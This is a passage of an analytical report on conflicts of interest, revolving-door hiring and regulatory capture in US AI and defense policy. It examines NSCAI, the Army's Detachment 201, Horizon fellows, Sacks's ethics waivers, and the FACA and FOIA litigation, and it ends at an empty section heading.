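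| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Still there in September 2026 | Also Army Reserve, from June 2025 |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | Still there in June 2026 | Also Army Reserve, from June 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Had left the post by June 2026 | Also Army Reserve, from June 2025 |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer, OpenAI | Until November 2024 | Adviser to Thinking Machines Lab; also Army Reserve, from June 2025 |

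Matheny had spent most of his career in government and research. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied his testimony to a House committee, he directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office and founded CSET at Georgetown. He joined the White House in the month that NSCAI published its final report, so one of the people asking the White House to act on AI was now helping to run its technology policy. Even with Matheny there, the White House never created the Technology Competitiveness Council that the commission had proposed. He was only a deputy assistant to the president and may have had other priorities.

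RAND (2022) announced Jason Matheny's appointment as its president in June of that year. He still held the post in June 2026, according to doc.surf's *Jason Gaverick Matheny*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry from that month.

Bajraktari's move to SCSP is a borderline case, since SCSP is a nonprofit and sells nothing to the Pentagon. The usual one-year ban on lobbying a former agency would have barely restricted him or the colleagues who went with him, because the agency had closed. Commissioners such as Andy Jassy of Amazon kept their company jobs while serving, so their service was closer to part-time advising than to a change of job.

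Kratsios has moved between industry and government more often than anyone else in the table. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he started in finance and spent seven years at investment firms connected with Peter Thiel. He joined the White House in 2017, and during Trump's first term he promoted a "light-touch" approach to AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. He then worked for Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems and sells to the Pentagon. Scale spent $860,000 on lobbying in 2024. He is now Trump's chief science and technology adviser, according to the Milken Institute's *Michael Kratsios*.

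Kratsios opposed heavy regulation before he worked at Scale, so his opposition to it in the White House is weak evidence of the company's influence. He worked for Thiel's firms earlier, and those years might have shaped his views, or the firms might have hired him because he already held them.

### Helberg's overlapping posts

While Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive and helped run the Hill and Valley Forum, he was also a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. (Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg* dates his term from 2022, and the Revolving Door Project from 2023.) He was still a commissioner in November 2024, when the commission recommended its Manhattan Project for AI. Palantir could have expected to benefit from the multiyear contracts in that plan, but the eleven other commissioners may have backed it for reasons unrelated to Palantir.

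He also gave to Trump's 2024 campaign, including $1 million to the political committee MAGA Inc. and $844,600 to a joint fund for Trump and the Republican Party. Trump may have picked him for the State Department job because of his knowledge of China and supply chains, his contacts among investors, his donations, or his agreement with Trump's policies, but the public record doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

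The Senate confirmed Helberg on October 7, 2025. In the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, which appointees sign themselves, he states that he resigned from his outside positions, sold what he had agreed to sell and received no ethics waivers. His consulting firm stopped doing business. He also says he is staying out of particular matters that involve anyone he worked for in the past year, or his husband's employer, the investment firm Khosla Ventures.

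Helberg's recusal from matters involving Palantir had probably expired by December 2026, because he left the company in 2025 and a former employer counts as recent for only a year. His recusal from matters involving Khosla Ventures lasts as long as his husband works there. Both recusals apply to matters in which the company is a party, such as a contract, and generally leave an official free to work on broad policy.

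Much of Helberg's work is broad policy. In December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, an international effort to build supply chains for AI that don't depend on China. He was due in India from December 5 to 7, 2026, to promote it, according to Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026). His department plans an investment fund with private partners, and the United States has pledged $250 million to it. Each choice of a company to invest in would be a particular matter, and the recusals could apply again.

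### Executives in uniform

On June 13, 2025, Sankar, Bosworth, Weil and McGrew became lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new Army Reserve unit for technology executives, which let them keep their civilian work. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers on "targeted projects". An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help with "broader conceptual things like talent management", such as how to recruit and train people with technical skills.

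Their work turned out to be wider than that. A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited them with influence on munitions supply chains, investments in the Army's own factories, autonomous systems and defenses against drones. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that they had also helped send software developers to combat units and applied ideas from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots.

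The second group, which joined on June 10, 2026, consists of Dane Knecht of the internet security company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. By then the Army had cut the time needed to bring in such officers from more than 18 months to about six.

Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen people about the first group, including officials in the Pentagon and Congress. Some hoped the executives would speed things up, and others worried about officers with a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. To guard against conflicts of interest, the Army requires members to stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, file a confidential disclosure form, and take yearly ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and the officers can't help choose vendors. Miller said that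 Sankar, for example, can't work on AI programs in his reserve role but has helped with talent management.

The ban on choosing vendors covers only the last stage of a purchase. Suppose an officer persuades a general that the Army needs software to coordinate large groups of drones. The Army writes a requirement, and a year later it asks for bids. The officer takes no part in the choice, but his company may be one of three that can do the work. The legal review of each task should catch this conflict, and it may well do so. But the Army doesn't publish the tasks or the reviews, and the disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders can't check.

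In August 2025, less than two months after Sankar was sworn in, the Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The timing is poor evidence of favoritism, because the agreement combined 75 existing contracts, and negotiations over a deal that large had almost certainly begun before June.

DefenseScoop asked Miller why the executives couldn't advise as civilians. He said they wanted to serve in uniform, and that units respond differently to someone who wears one and can be deployed. That may be true of soldiers in the field, but it matters less for advising generals on supply chains. A side effect of commissioning the seven executives is that they don't have to meet in public, as they often would on a federal advisory committee.

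In February 2026 POGO asked Congress to include stricter rules for special government employees in the fiscal 2027 NDAA. One bill it recommended would limit how long they can serve and list them in a public database. Another would bar those who work for large federal contractors from communicating with agencies that have contracts with their employers. A third would deny government contracts to special government employees, their close relatives and the companies they control. Federal law puts reserve officers on short training duty in the same category, so the second bill could prevent Sankar from advising the Army unless Congress added an exception.

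### Staff paid by a foundation

Most of these executives have companies that might gain from their advice. In a different arrangement, a foundation paid for people who helped write AI policy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, placed the fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

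Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to a passage of the article quoted in The New American, a conservative magazine. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that fall to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Critics questioned whose interests the fellows served. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders was married to Anthropic's president. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of POGO said the AI industry was in effect "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules, which he called a conflict of interest. Separately, the AI researcher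 Deborah Raji argued that licensing would favor a few rich companies because small ones couldn't afford to comply.

Critics also thought the fellows would lead Congress to neglect present harms, such as biased software, because Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophes that future AI systems might cause. Fortune (2023) summarized this concern as a focus on "the technology's long-term risks". This kind of agenda-setting could happen even if every fellow were honest and no company gained anything.

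Horizon replied that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it didn't screen applicants for their views. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon was a separate organization. According to The New American, he said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

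These replies don't settle the second complaint. A program that accepts people of all opinions can still attract mostly those who worry about advanced AI if it advertises where they gather. Each congressional office also chose whether to take a fellow and what work to assign. A free specialist resembles Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy, which their theory predicts will lead an office to do more work on a subject the senator already cared about.

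Blumenthal's licensing plan is the best test of whether a fellow changed policy, and the evidence that one did is thin. OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly recommended licensing in May 2023 at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so the senator had a prominent source for the idea with or without a fellow. The roadmap that Schumer's group published the next year didn't call for licensing, even though three of the four senators in the group had Horizon fellows. Fortune's account, which described influence wielded "covertly", also seems to overstate the secrecy, since Politico learned of the fellow's OpenAI job from a biography on Horizon's own website.

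Horizon has continued to place fellows since then. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. All the fellows who finished the program had stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that encourages donors to support the program. This is a good result for donors, because a year or two of salary can start a long career. It also means a count of current fellows understates the program's reach, since former fellows may now be permanent staff.

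### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Politico linked RAND to the order's reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND defended its part in the order as the kind of analysis it provides to officials.

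Matheny connects several of these organizations. He worked in the White House until the year before the order, ran RAND while it helped with the draft, and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. He presumably knew whom to contact, but he had also spent years on these questions, and officials who wanted technical help on AI might have called RAND whoever was in charge.

The reporting provision could also have come from elsewhere. The July 2023 commitments already included safety testing, so requiring companies to report the results was a fairly obvious next step. RAND's drafts might show whether it proposed the provision or supplied technical details, such as how much computing power should trigger a report. The provision was in force for less than 15 months before Trump revoked the order.

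### What a senator's departure costs a lobbyist

Clients may hire a former Senate aide for her knowledge of policy, her friendships in the Senate, or both, and her fee alone isn't enough to tell which. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found a way to separate the two. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator still knows as much about health care or defense, but she has lost her best contact. A sudden fall in her revenue should therefore show roughly what the contact was worth.

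The three economists compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the senator left, adjusting for changes in other lobbyists' revenue. For example, suppose two former aides each bring in $500,000 a year, and one of their senators retires. The following year, her revenue falls to $395,000, while the other aide's grows to $520,000 because business is good. Her revenue has fallen 21 percent from the previous year, but it is 24 percent below the $520,000 she would probably have brought in if her senator had stayed.

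Those figures are invented, but Blanes i Vidal and colleagues did find a 24 percent drop. It was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the departing senator was more senior. *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists*, an earlier column on the research (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen 2010), put the loss at 20 percent, or $177,000 a year.

The drop in the lobbyists' revenue didn't continue an earlier trend, and it also appeared in a small group of senators whose departures were unexpected, according to the working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). These findings address the possibility that revenue might have been falling anyway, since senators often leave when their influence is already fading.

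This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections. Some of the other 76 percent of the revenue may also be payment for connections, since a former aide knows other senators, their staff and people in the agencies. But part of the lost revenue may have been payment for knowledge. After years in an office, she can predict which arguments will persuade that senator, and that knowledge becomes worthless when the senator retires.

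Hall and Deardorff's theory offers another explanation. When a lobbyist's old boss leaves office, the drafts and research she gives away are as good as before, but the person most likely to use them is gone. Her revenue would then fall even if she had never sold private meetings.

The study also measures what clients pay, not what policy they get. Companies might overpay for connections that seldom change legislation.

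### Counting former officials at contractors

In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 52 defense contractors had employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2006, most of them at seven companies. GAO estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine could have been working on contracts they had overseen or helped to award.

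The companies had reported only 1,263 such employees, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2008). GAO got the larger number from tax records. Any rule that relies on contractors to identify the former officials they employ could therefore miss about half of them.

A second count, published in 2021, looked at 14 major contractors.

| Who left the Pentagon, 2014 to 2019 | Number who left | Working for the 14 contractors in 2019 | Share |
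|---|---|---|---|
| Senior and acquisition officials | 100,660 | 1,718 | 1.7 percent |
| Everyone else | 1,397,222 | 35,314 | 2.5 percent |

The headcounts come from GAO, and the shares are calculated from them. Senior and acquisition officials were less likely than other former employees to be working for these companies, though critics of the revolving door often cite the 1,718 who were. One might expect the opposite if the contractors were mainly hiring people for their influence. Age probably explains part of the difference, since many senior people retire for good. One general can also be worth more to a company than a hundred mechanics, so the shares don't measure influence.

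The two reports cover different companies, so the difference between 2,435 and 1,718 doesn't show a decline. Neither report provides much information about AI firms. A colonel who joined a software startup would be counted only if the startup were on GAO's list, and a retired admiral who advised it through his own consulting firm might not be counted at all.

### Access or expertise

People usually explain these hires as a way to gain either access or expertise. The timing of Kratsios's move to Scale AI in 2021 is weak evidence for expertise, because his party had just lost the White House and his closest political contacts were out of power. A company that mainly wanted access to the president's staff would have done better to hire a Democrat. Access could still have mattered, because Kratsios had also run the Pentagon's research office, where many of the career staff would have stayed on,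 and Scale may have expected his party to return to power.

Both explanations could be right about Detachment 201. The Army may well be getting useful advice from people it couldn't afford to hire full time. The executives spend time with units and hear from senior officers what the Army needs. They can obey every recusal rule and still go back to work with a better idea of what the Army will want to buy in three years. A competitor without an officer in the detachment would have to wait for the Army to publish its requirements.

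## Conflicts of interest and the rules on open meetings

The Army's recusal rules for its technology executives are one of several legal tools for handling conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a private stake that could influence how someone carries out a public duty. Suppose a commissioner owns $1 million of shares in a cloud computing company and votes on whether to advise the Pentagon to store more data with such companies. She has a conflict even if the advice is sound and she would have given it without the shares.

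A person can be biased without having a stake in the outcome. A retired general may favor drones because of what he saw in combat, even though he would lose nothing if the Pentagon bought none. Corruption involves a deal, such as an official taking money in return for a decision. An official and a company can also share an opinion, as Kratsios and Scale AI may have done on regulation. Ethics rules concentrate on stakes, such as shareholdings, because ethics officers can look them up, which they can't do with motives.

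### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and waiver

Managing a conflict of interest starts with disclosure. Senior full-time officials and members of Congress list their holdings on public forms. Most part-time advisers file confidential forms, as the Army's executives do.

Recusal means staying out of a decision. A criminal statute bars executive branch employees from taking a personal and substantial part in any "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Warren (2022), in a letter to the defense secretary, puts the penalties at up to five years in prison, or up to $110,107 per violation in a civil case. A particular matter can be a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, but not broad policy that affects many different groups. The commissioner with cloud shares could recommend that the whole government use more AI, but she should recuse herself from choosing a cloud supplier.

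Divestment means selling the asset, which ends the conflict. It can be expensive, because shares in a startup are hard to sell quickly. Full-time officials who have to sell can postpone the tax on their gains, but special government employees can't.

A waiver is written permission to work on a matter despite having a financial stake in it. The official who appoints someone can grant one after finding that the stake is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. For members of federal advisory committees, the official can instead find that the government's need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. The regulations allow the official to compare the stake with the person's total wealth, which helps rich people. For example, a $5 million holding, more than most officials will ever own, would be only 1 percent of a $500 million fortune.

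Whether people must use these tools depends on their legal status and little on their influence. NSCAI's commissioners were federal employees by law, although they kept their outside jobs. The same criminal statute covers special government employees, such as Sacks during his time at the White House. It doesn't cover the "representatives" whom agencies pick to speak for an industry on some advisory committees.

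The federal conflict-of-interest statute doesn't apply to a guest from industry at a private forum. He can own half of a drone company and urge a senator over dinner to fund drone purchases. An executive branch official at the same table still can't work on a contract that affects the value of her own shares when she returns to the office. The statute doesn't cover Congress, so it doesn't stop the senator from doing such work.

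### Which meetings FACA opens

FACA deals with a different problem, advice that the public can't hear. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) divides the act's definition of an advisory committee into four parts. There must be a committee or similar group. A statute, the president or an agency must have established it, or the president or an agency must "utilize" it. Its purpose must be to advise the president or an agency. And it must have at least some members who aren't full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

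A committee that fits this definition must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, let the public attend, and make its papers available. Its membership should represent a fair balance of views. It can close sessions on subjects such as classified information, and Congress can exempt a committee altogether, as it did with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission.

Hill and Valley doesn't meet the second part of the definition, because private organizers founded it and choose the guests. In 1989 the Supreme Court read the word "utilize" narrowly, which weakens the argument that officials utilize a forum when they go there for ideas. The Justice Department had long asked a committee of the American Bar Association to rate possible federal judges. The Court held that FACA didn't apply to the committee, partly because a literal reading of "utilize" would cover almost any group an official consulted.

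Schumer's AI Insight Forums don't meet the third part because they advised senators. A meeting with a single company doesn't meet the first. FACA regulations also exclude meetings where attendees give individual views and nobody asks for joint advice. The White House would probably describe its 2026 sessions with AI companies this way. The companies that signed the September accord agreed to keep meeting about safety standards. If an agency convened those meetings and asked for joint recommendations, FACA might apply. It almost certainly doesn't apply if the companies run the meetings themselves.

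### The suit against the AI commission

NSCAI held its first five full meetings in private between March 2019 and January 2020. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Pentagon and then the commission for records and access to meetings. Neither provided them, and in September 2019 EPIC sued under FACA and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request an agency's existing records.

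The government first argued that FOIA didn't cover NSCAI because it wasn't an "agency". McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, rejected this mainly on the wording of the statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and the law that created NSCAI called it an independent establishment in that branch. The same law expressly exempted Solarium from FOIA, so Congress could have exempted NSCAI too if it had wanted to.

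The government also pointed out that courts exempt White House units whose only job is to advise the president, and argued that NSCAI likewise had no power of its own. The judge replied that the exemption applies only to units inside the White House, and that NSCAI was not one of them.

After losing, the government argued that an agency can't also be an advisory committee, so FACA couldn't apply. The same judge rejected this argument in June 2020 because "agency" has two legal meanings. FACA uses an older definition, which courts limit to bodies with "substantial independent authority", such as the power to make binding decisions. Congress widened the definition in 1974, but only for FOIA. NSCAI could make recommendations but couldn't issue orders or compel testimony, so it was an agency only under the wider definition. The precedents the government cited at most prevented agencies under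 the older definition from being advisory committees, so NSCAI could be both.

The government's other argument was that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted NSCAI from FACA as a group of government insiders. The judge found that they were not permanent, because the commission was temporary, and that their work was intermittent rather than part-time, because they all had other jobs and the full commission met only every other month. He quoted an appeals court's warning that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if agencies could turn private citizens into insiders by hiring them for two days.

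The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia therefore ordered NSCAI to announce its meetings, open them and publish its records.

### What came out and what stayed secret

The first public meeting took place on July 20, 2020. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reports that the commissioners approved all 35 recommendations unanimously, which suggests that they had settled any disagreements beforehand. Later discussions revealed more. Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020) reports that in October, Google's Andrew Moore doubted whether the commission should assume it knew how to deal with malicious uses of AI.

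NSCAI had already prepared its March 2020 recommendations entirely in private when the order came. They included the hiring guidance that Congress copied into the fiscal 2021 NDAA.

The commission released thousands of pages of records in 14 batches from January 2020 to February 2021. They include summaries of closed working groups, commissioners' emails, and an internal report that criticized China's surveillance but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. Another document advised the commission on best practices for bodies like it but made no recommendations about transparency, according to EPIC (2020). Schmidt's emails showed that he had a close relationship with members of Congress.

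NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), a list of what it withheld and why, lists the eight pages of minutes from its first full meeting and a 33-page spreadsheet of staff contacts with outside organizations. The commission said that outsiders had given it some of this information in confidence and that disclosure would discourage frank discussion. Those reasons are plausible, but the spreadsheet might have been the best evidence of which companies and groups the commission was listening to in its first months.

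EPIC also asked for the commissioners' ethics forms. It learned that Schmidt's was 38 pages long, when such forms rarely exceed a dozen, according to EPIC (2021). In the November 2020 letter accompanying that batch of records, the commission said it was withholding 17 documents, totaling 155 pages, in full (NSCAI, 2020).

Opening the meetings gave critics a chance to comment, but EPIC didn't get the binding limits on government use of AI that it had asked for. The final report recommended safeguards such as risk assessments and an independent auditor, but proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact. The suit ended in July 2021 with a settlement over EPIC's legal fees. Neither FOIA nor FACA covers SCSP, NSCAI's private successor.

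In a newer lawsuit, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is seeking records on the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. *Complaint* (2026), filed on September 1, asks for the framework's text, its participants, their terms and its legal basis. The group says it isn't seeking classified material. Two of the four defendants, the national cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, are part of the White House organization, so the exemption for purely advisory units could matter. Protect Democracy argues that both are agencies, noting that one has FOIA regulations and the other has proposed some.

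Protect Democracy relies only on FOIA, so it is asking for existing records rather than access to future meetings. It also argues that the information could be out of date within weeks because companies release new models so often. After suing, EPIC waited four months for its first records from NSCAI and eight months for the FACA ruling.

### Eric Schmidt's investments

In October 2022, a year after NSCAI closed, CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. He had also personally invested in Beacon, a startup that uses AI to manage freight, which he disclosed to the government but the public didn't know about.

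The news site Protocol then examined Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture capital firm. According to Warren's summary of its findings, the firm had backed companies that won federal contracts, some of them while Schmidt chaired NSCAI or the Defense Innovation Board, a standing Pentagon advisory committee. One was Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force chose for work worth up to $950 million. The Air Force gave dozens of other companies the same ceiling, so the figure doesn't show what Rebellion earned.

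The final report also named a robotics startup, Covariant, among the companies in a position to win an important software market. Schmidt is an investor in a fund that backed Covariant, according to the Sherbrooke Record. His investments would not all have benefited from the same advice. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* presents a $17 million investment his foundation made in 2019 as a link to that industry. Schmidt was warning Congress about Chinese AI, and an investor in Chinese AI has little to gain from such warnings.

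In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the defense secretary ten questions. She asked whether Schmidt or other members of the two bodies had received waivers, whether anyone had told them to sell assets, and whether the Pentagon had known about Beacon and advised Schmidt to recuse himself. She argued that NSCAI's recommendations could send money to Schmidt and his business partners, who had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. She also quoted Schmidt's claim that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

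The defense secretary may not have been the right person to ask about NSCAI. Congress had paid for the commission out of Pentagon funds, but as McFadden noted, it wasn't part of the department. The Defense Innovation Board was part of the department, so the secretary was responsible for its ethics reviews.

Schmidt's spokeswoman told CNBC that he had followed all the rules, and the public evidence is consistent with that. The report in the Sherbrooke Record found that he had broadly met his filing requirements, with no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule. Ethics advisers still considered some of the investments a conflict of interest. The law required him to disclose his holdings to ethics officials, but not to the public, and to stay out of particular matters that affected those holdings unless he had a waiver.

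Many of NSCAI's recommendations were probably too broad to count as particular matters. Doubling research spending across the government, for example, would help hundreds of companies and universities. The tax credit for chip factories comes closer to counting as one because it benefits a single industry, and Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt's network of investments stood to gain from the chip law. To judge whether he should have recused himself, one would need to know what he owned when the commission discussed the credit and whether he took part in the discussion.

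### The two commissioners who abstained

Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft handled their conflicts more visibly. When the commission approved its final report in March 2021, both abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reports. Chapter 2 covers the foundations of future defense, and chapter 11 covers accelerating AI innovation, including the research funding and the shared computing resource, which might involve buying cloud computing from Google or Microsoft.

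Horvitz said he stayed out of developing recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). Staying out of that work matters more than abstaining from the vote, because by March 2021 the chapters were already written and other commissioners had enough votes to pass them.

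Moore's abstention may have come late in the process. In June 2019 he chaired a working group session at the Pentagon on federal AI research funding, which Schmidt and Horvitz also attended, according to NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research Summary of Conclusions* (2020). The session reviewed existing programs. Chairing it doesn't show that he drafted any of chapter 11, but someone who leads early discussions can influence the recommendations without voting on them.

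News accounts of the vote don't mention abstentions by Safra Catz of Oracle or Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, the other two commissioners from cloud companies. They may have stepped aside earlier, or an ethics official may have decided they didn't need to. Without published recusals, outsiders can't tell whether the four were treating similar conflicts differently.

### David Sacks's waivers

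Moore and Horvitz could abstain from two of the report's 16 chapters and still do most of their job. Sacks, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, would have had little left to do if he had stayed out of everything that affected his investments. He was also still a partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded and which has backed the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit. He therefore sold some of his holdings and got waivers for others.

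In a memo of March 5, 2025, quoted by The Lever, the White House counsel waived Sacks's conflicts of interest "regarding particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". The waiver let him work on rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry, but it didn't cover matters involving only one company. Its legal basis was the provision on financial stakes too small to affect an official's work, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. A second waiver covered AI.

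Sacks sold holdings that included Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still had, at least 449 of them in AI-related companies that his policies might help. The count includes stakes held through Craft, and it gives every company equal weight, so a small software firm that added a chatbot counts as much as Anduril. The value of the stakes would better indicate how much he stood to gain.

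Sacks wrote on X that the newspaper's reporters had spent five months making accusations that he had disproved in detail. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the government's ethics office had told him which kinds of AI investments to sell, and that public service had cost him money.

A waiver permits a conflict of interest without removing it, so an official can follow the rules and still have a conflict. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the waivers the White House granted Sacks were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis, according to Michigan Public (2025). The White House counsel worked for Trump, who wanted Sacks's help. A month before the first waiver, Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics, who might have objected.

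Sacks's part-time status, with its 130-day limit, also came into question in a letter that September from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

By July 2026 Sacks had left the adviser's post, according to the Revolving Door Project. He was by then co-chairing the president's science council, a FACA committee that has to hold open meetings. He never had to do that as an individual adviser. The rule doesn't cover his private conversations with the president, such as the one in May 2026 when he reportedly warned Trump about testing AI models.

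### Which rules reach which meetings

| Kind of convening | Open meetings under FACA | Records under FOIA | Conflict rules for private participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission | Yes, if it advises the president or agencies and Congress hasn't exempted it; NSCAI was covered and Solarium wasn't | Depends on the law that created it; NSCAI was covered and Solarium wasn't | Members who are federal employees must disclose, and must recuse, divest or get a waiver |
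| Standing advisory committee | Yes, unless Congress exempts it | Yes, for records the agency holds | The same for special government employees; industry representatives are outside the criminal statute |
| Expo or think-tank event | No | Only records that a federal agency holds, such as an official's speech or emails | None for sponsors and speakers from companies |
| Invitation-only forum | No | The same as for an expo | None for guests |
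| Closed-door meeting | Usually no; possibly, if an agency sets up a group to give joint advice | Agency records only; Congress and the president's closest advisers are outside the law | None for executives; special government employees keep their usual duties |

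## Whether this amounts to capture

Capture occurs when an industry's influence steers public policy toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. This can happen even when officials follow every conflict-of-interest rule, because those rules address an official's private stake rather than the resulting policy.

Neither influence nor bad policy amounts to capture on its own, because companies can persuade officials to adopt good rules, and officials can make bad ones by mistake without any company's influence.

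### Three accounts of capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that applies to them, and that it mainly benefits them. His *The theory of economic regulation* lists four things companies want from government: cash, protection from new competitors, rules that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices.

One of his main examples was the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the train. Across the country, limits tended to be stricter where railroads made short hauls, which trucks could most easily take over, and looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were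 better. The link with good roads does not clearly support the theory, because a state that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better.

Stigler's discussion of oil import quotas is closer to AI policy, because people defended the quotas as a national security measure. By his figures they cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred quotas because new companies would have entered the business to share a cash subsidy. He argued that defense was not the real purpose, because a tariff would also have kept out foreign oil, and the Treasury would have collected the profit.

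His argument suggests a useful check on AI policies, which is whether a different measure would have provided the same security while giving the companies less. The tax credit for chip factories does fairly well on one part of this check, since any company that builds a factory can claim it, including new competitors. However, few companies can afford to build one.

Even admirers of Stigler's theory think he went too far. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, which is published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says he "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that rules can help the public on balance and still favor big companies. Drug approval rules, for example, may protect patients while imposing costs that large manufacturers can afford more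 easily than small ones.

Stigler also thought that researchers should work out a law's purpose from its effects. This makes capture too easy to find, because nearly every policy leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should do three things:

- State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
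- Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- Show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a policy, or benefited from it, isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss also distrust boasts and predictions. In 1892 a railroad lawyer, Richard Olney, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view. The letter shows only what Olney expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Jacob Helberg's claim that legislation comes out of conversations at the Hill and Valley Forum and Schmidt's remark about how much NSCAI changed one bill are weak evidence for a similar reason.

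Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 billion to the public, and lobbying weakens it until it is worth $6 billion. That is weak capture, because people are still better off with the rule than without it. If lobbying turned the rule into one that cost the public a net $2 billion, that would be strong capture. Capture can also work by weakening or removing rules, which they call corrosive capture. This kind matters most for AI, where critics worry more about missing rules than excessive ones.

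A third account concerns officials who sincerely believe they are serving the public. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that they can pick up an industry's views through shared identity, respect for high-status people, and social ties. He draws on experiments in which these influences affect behavior without good reason. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although platoons were assigned at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random.

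This could apply to an official who dines with famous founders, or a general advised by an executive in the same uniform. But Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that such influences decided a policy, because people can nearly always give other reasons for what they believe. Carpenter and Moss would call the result capture only if companies had set out to shape officials' views for their own gain and this had harmed the public.

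### What AI policy experts told researchers

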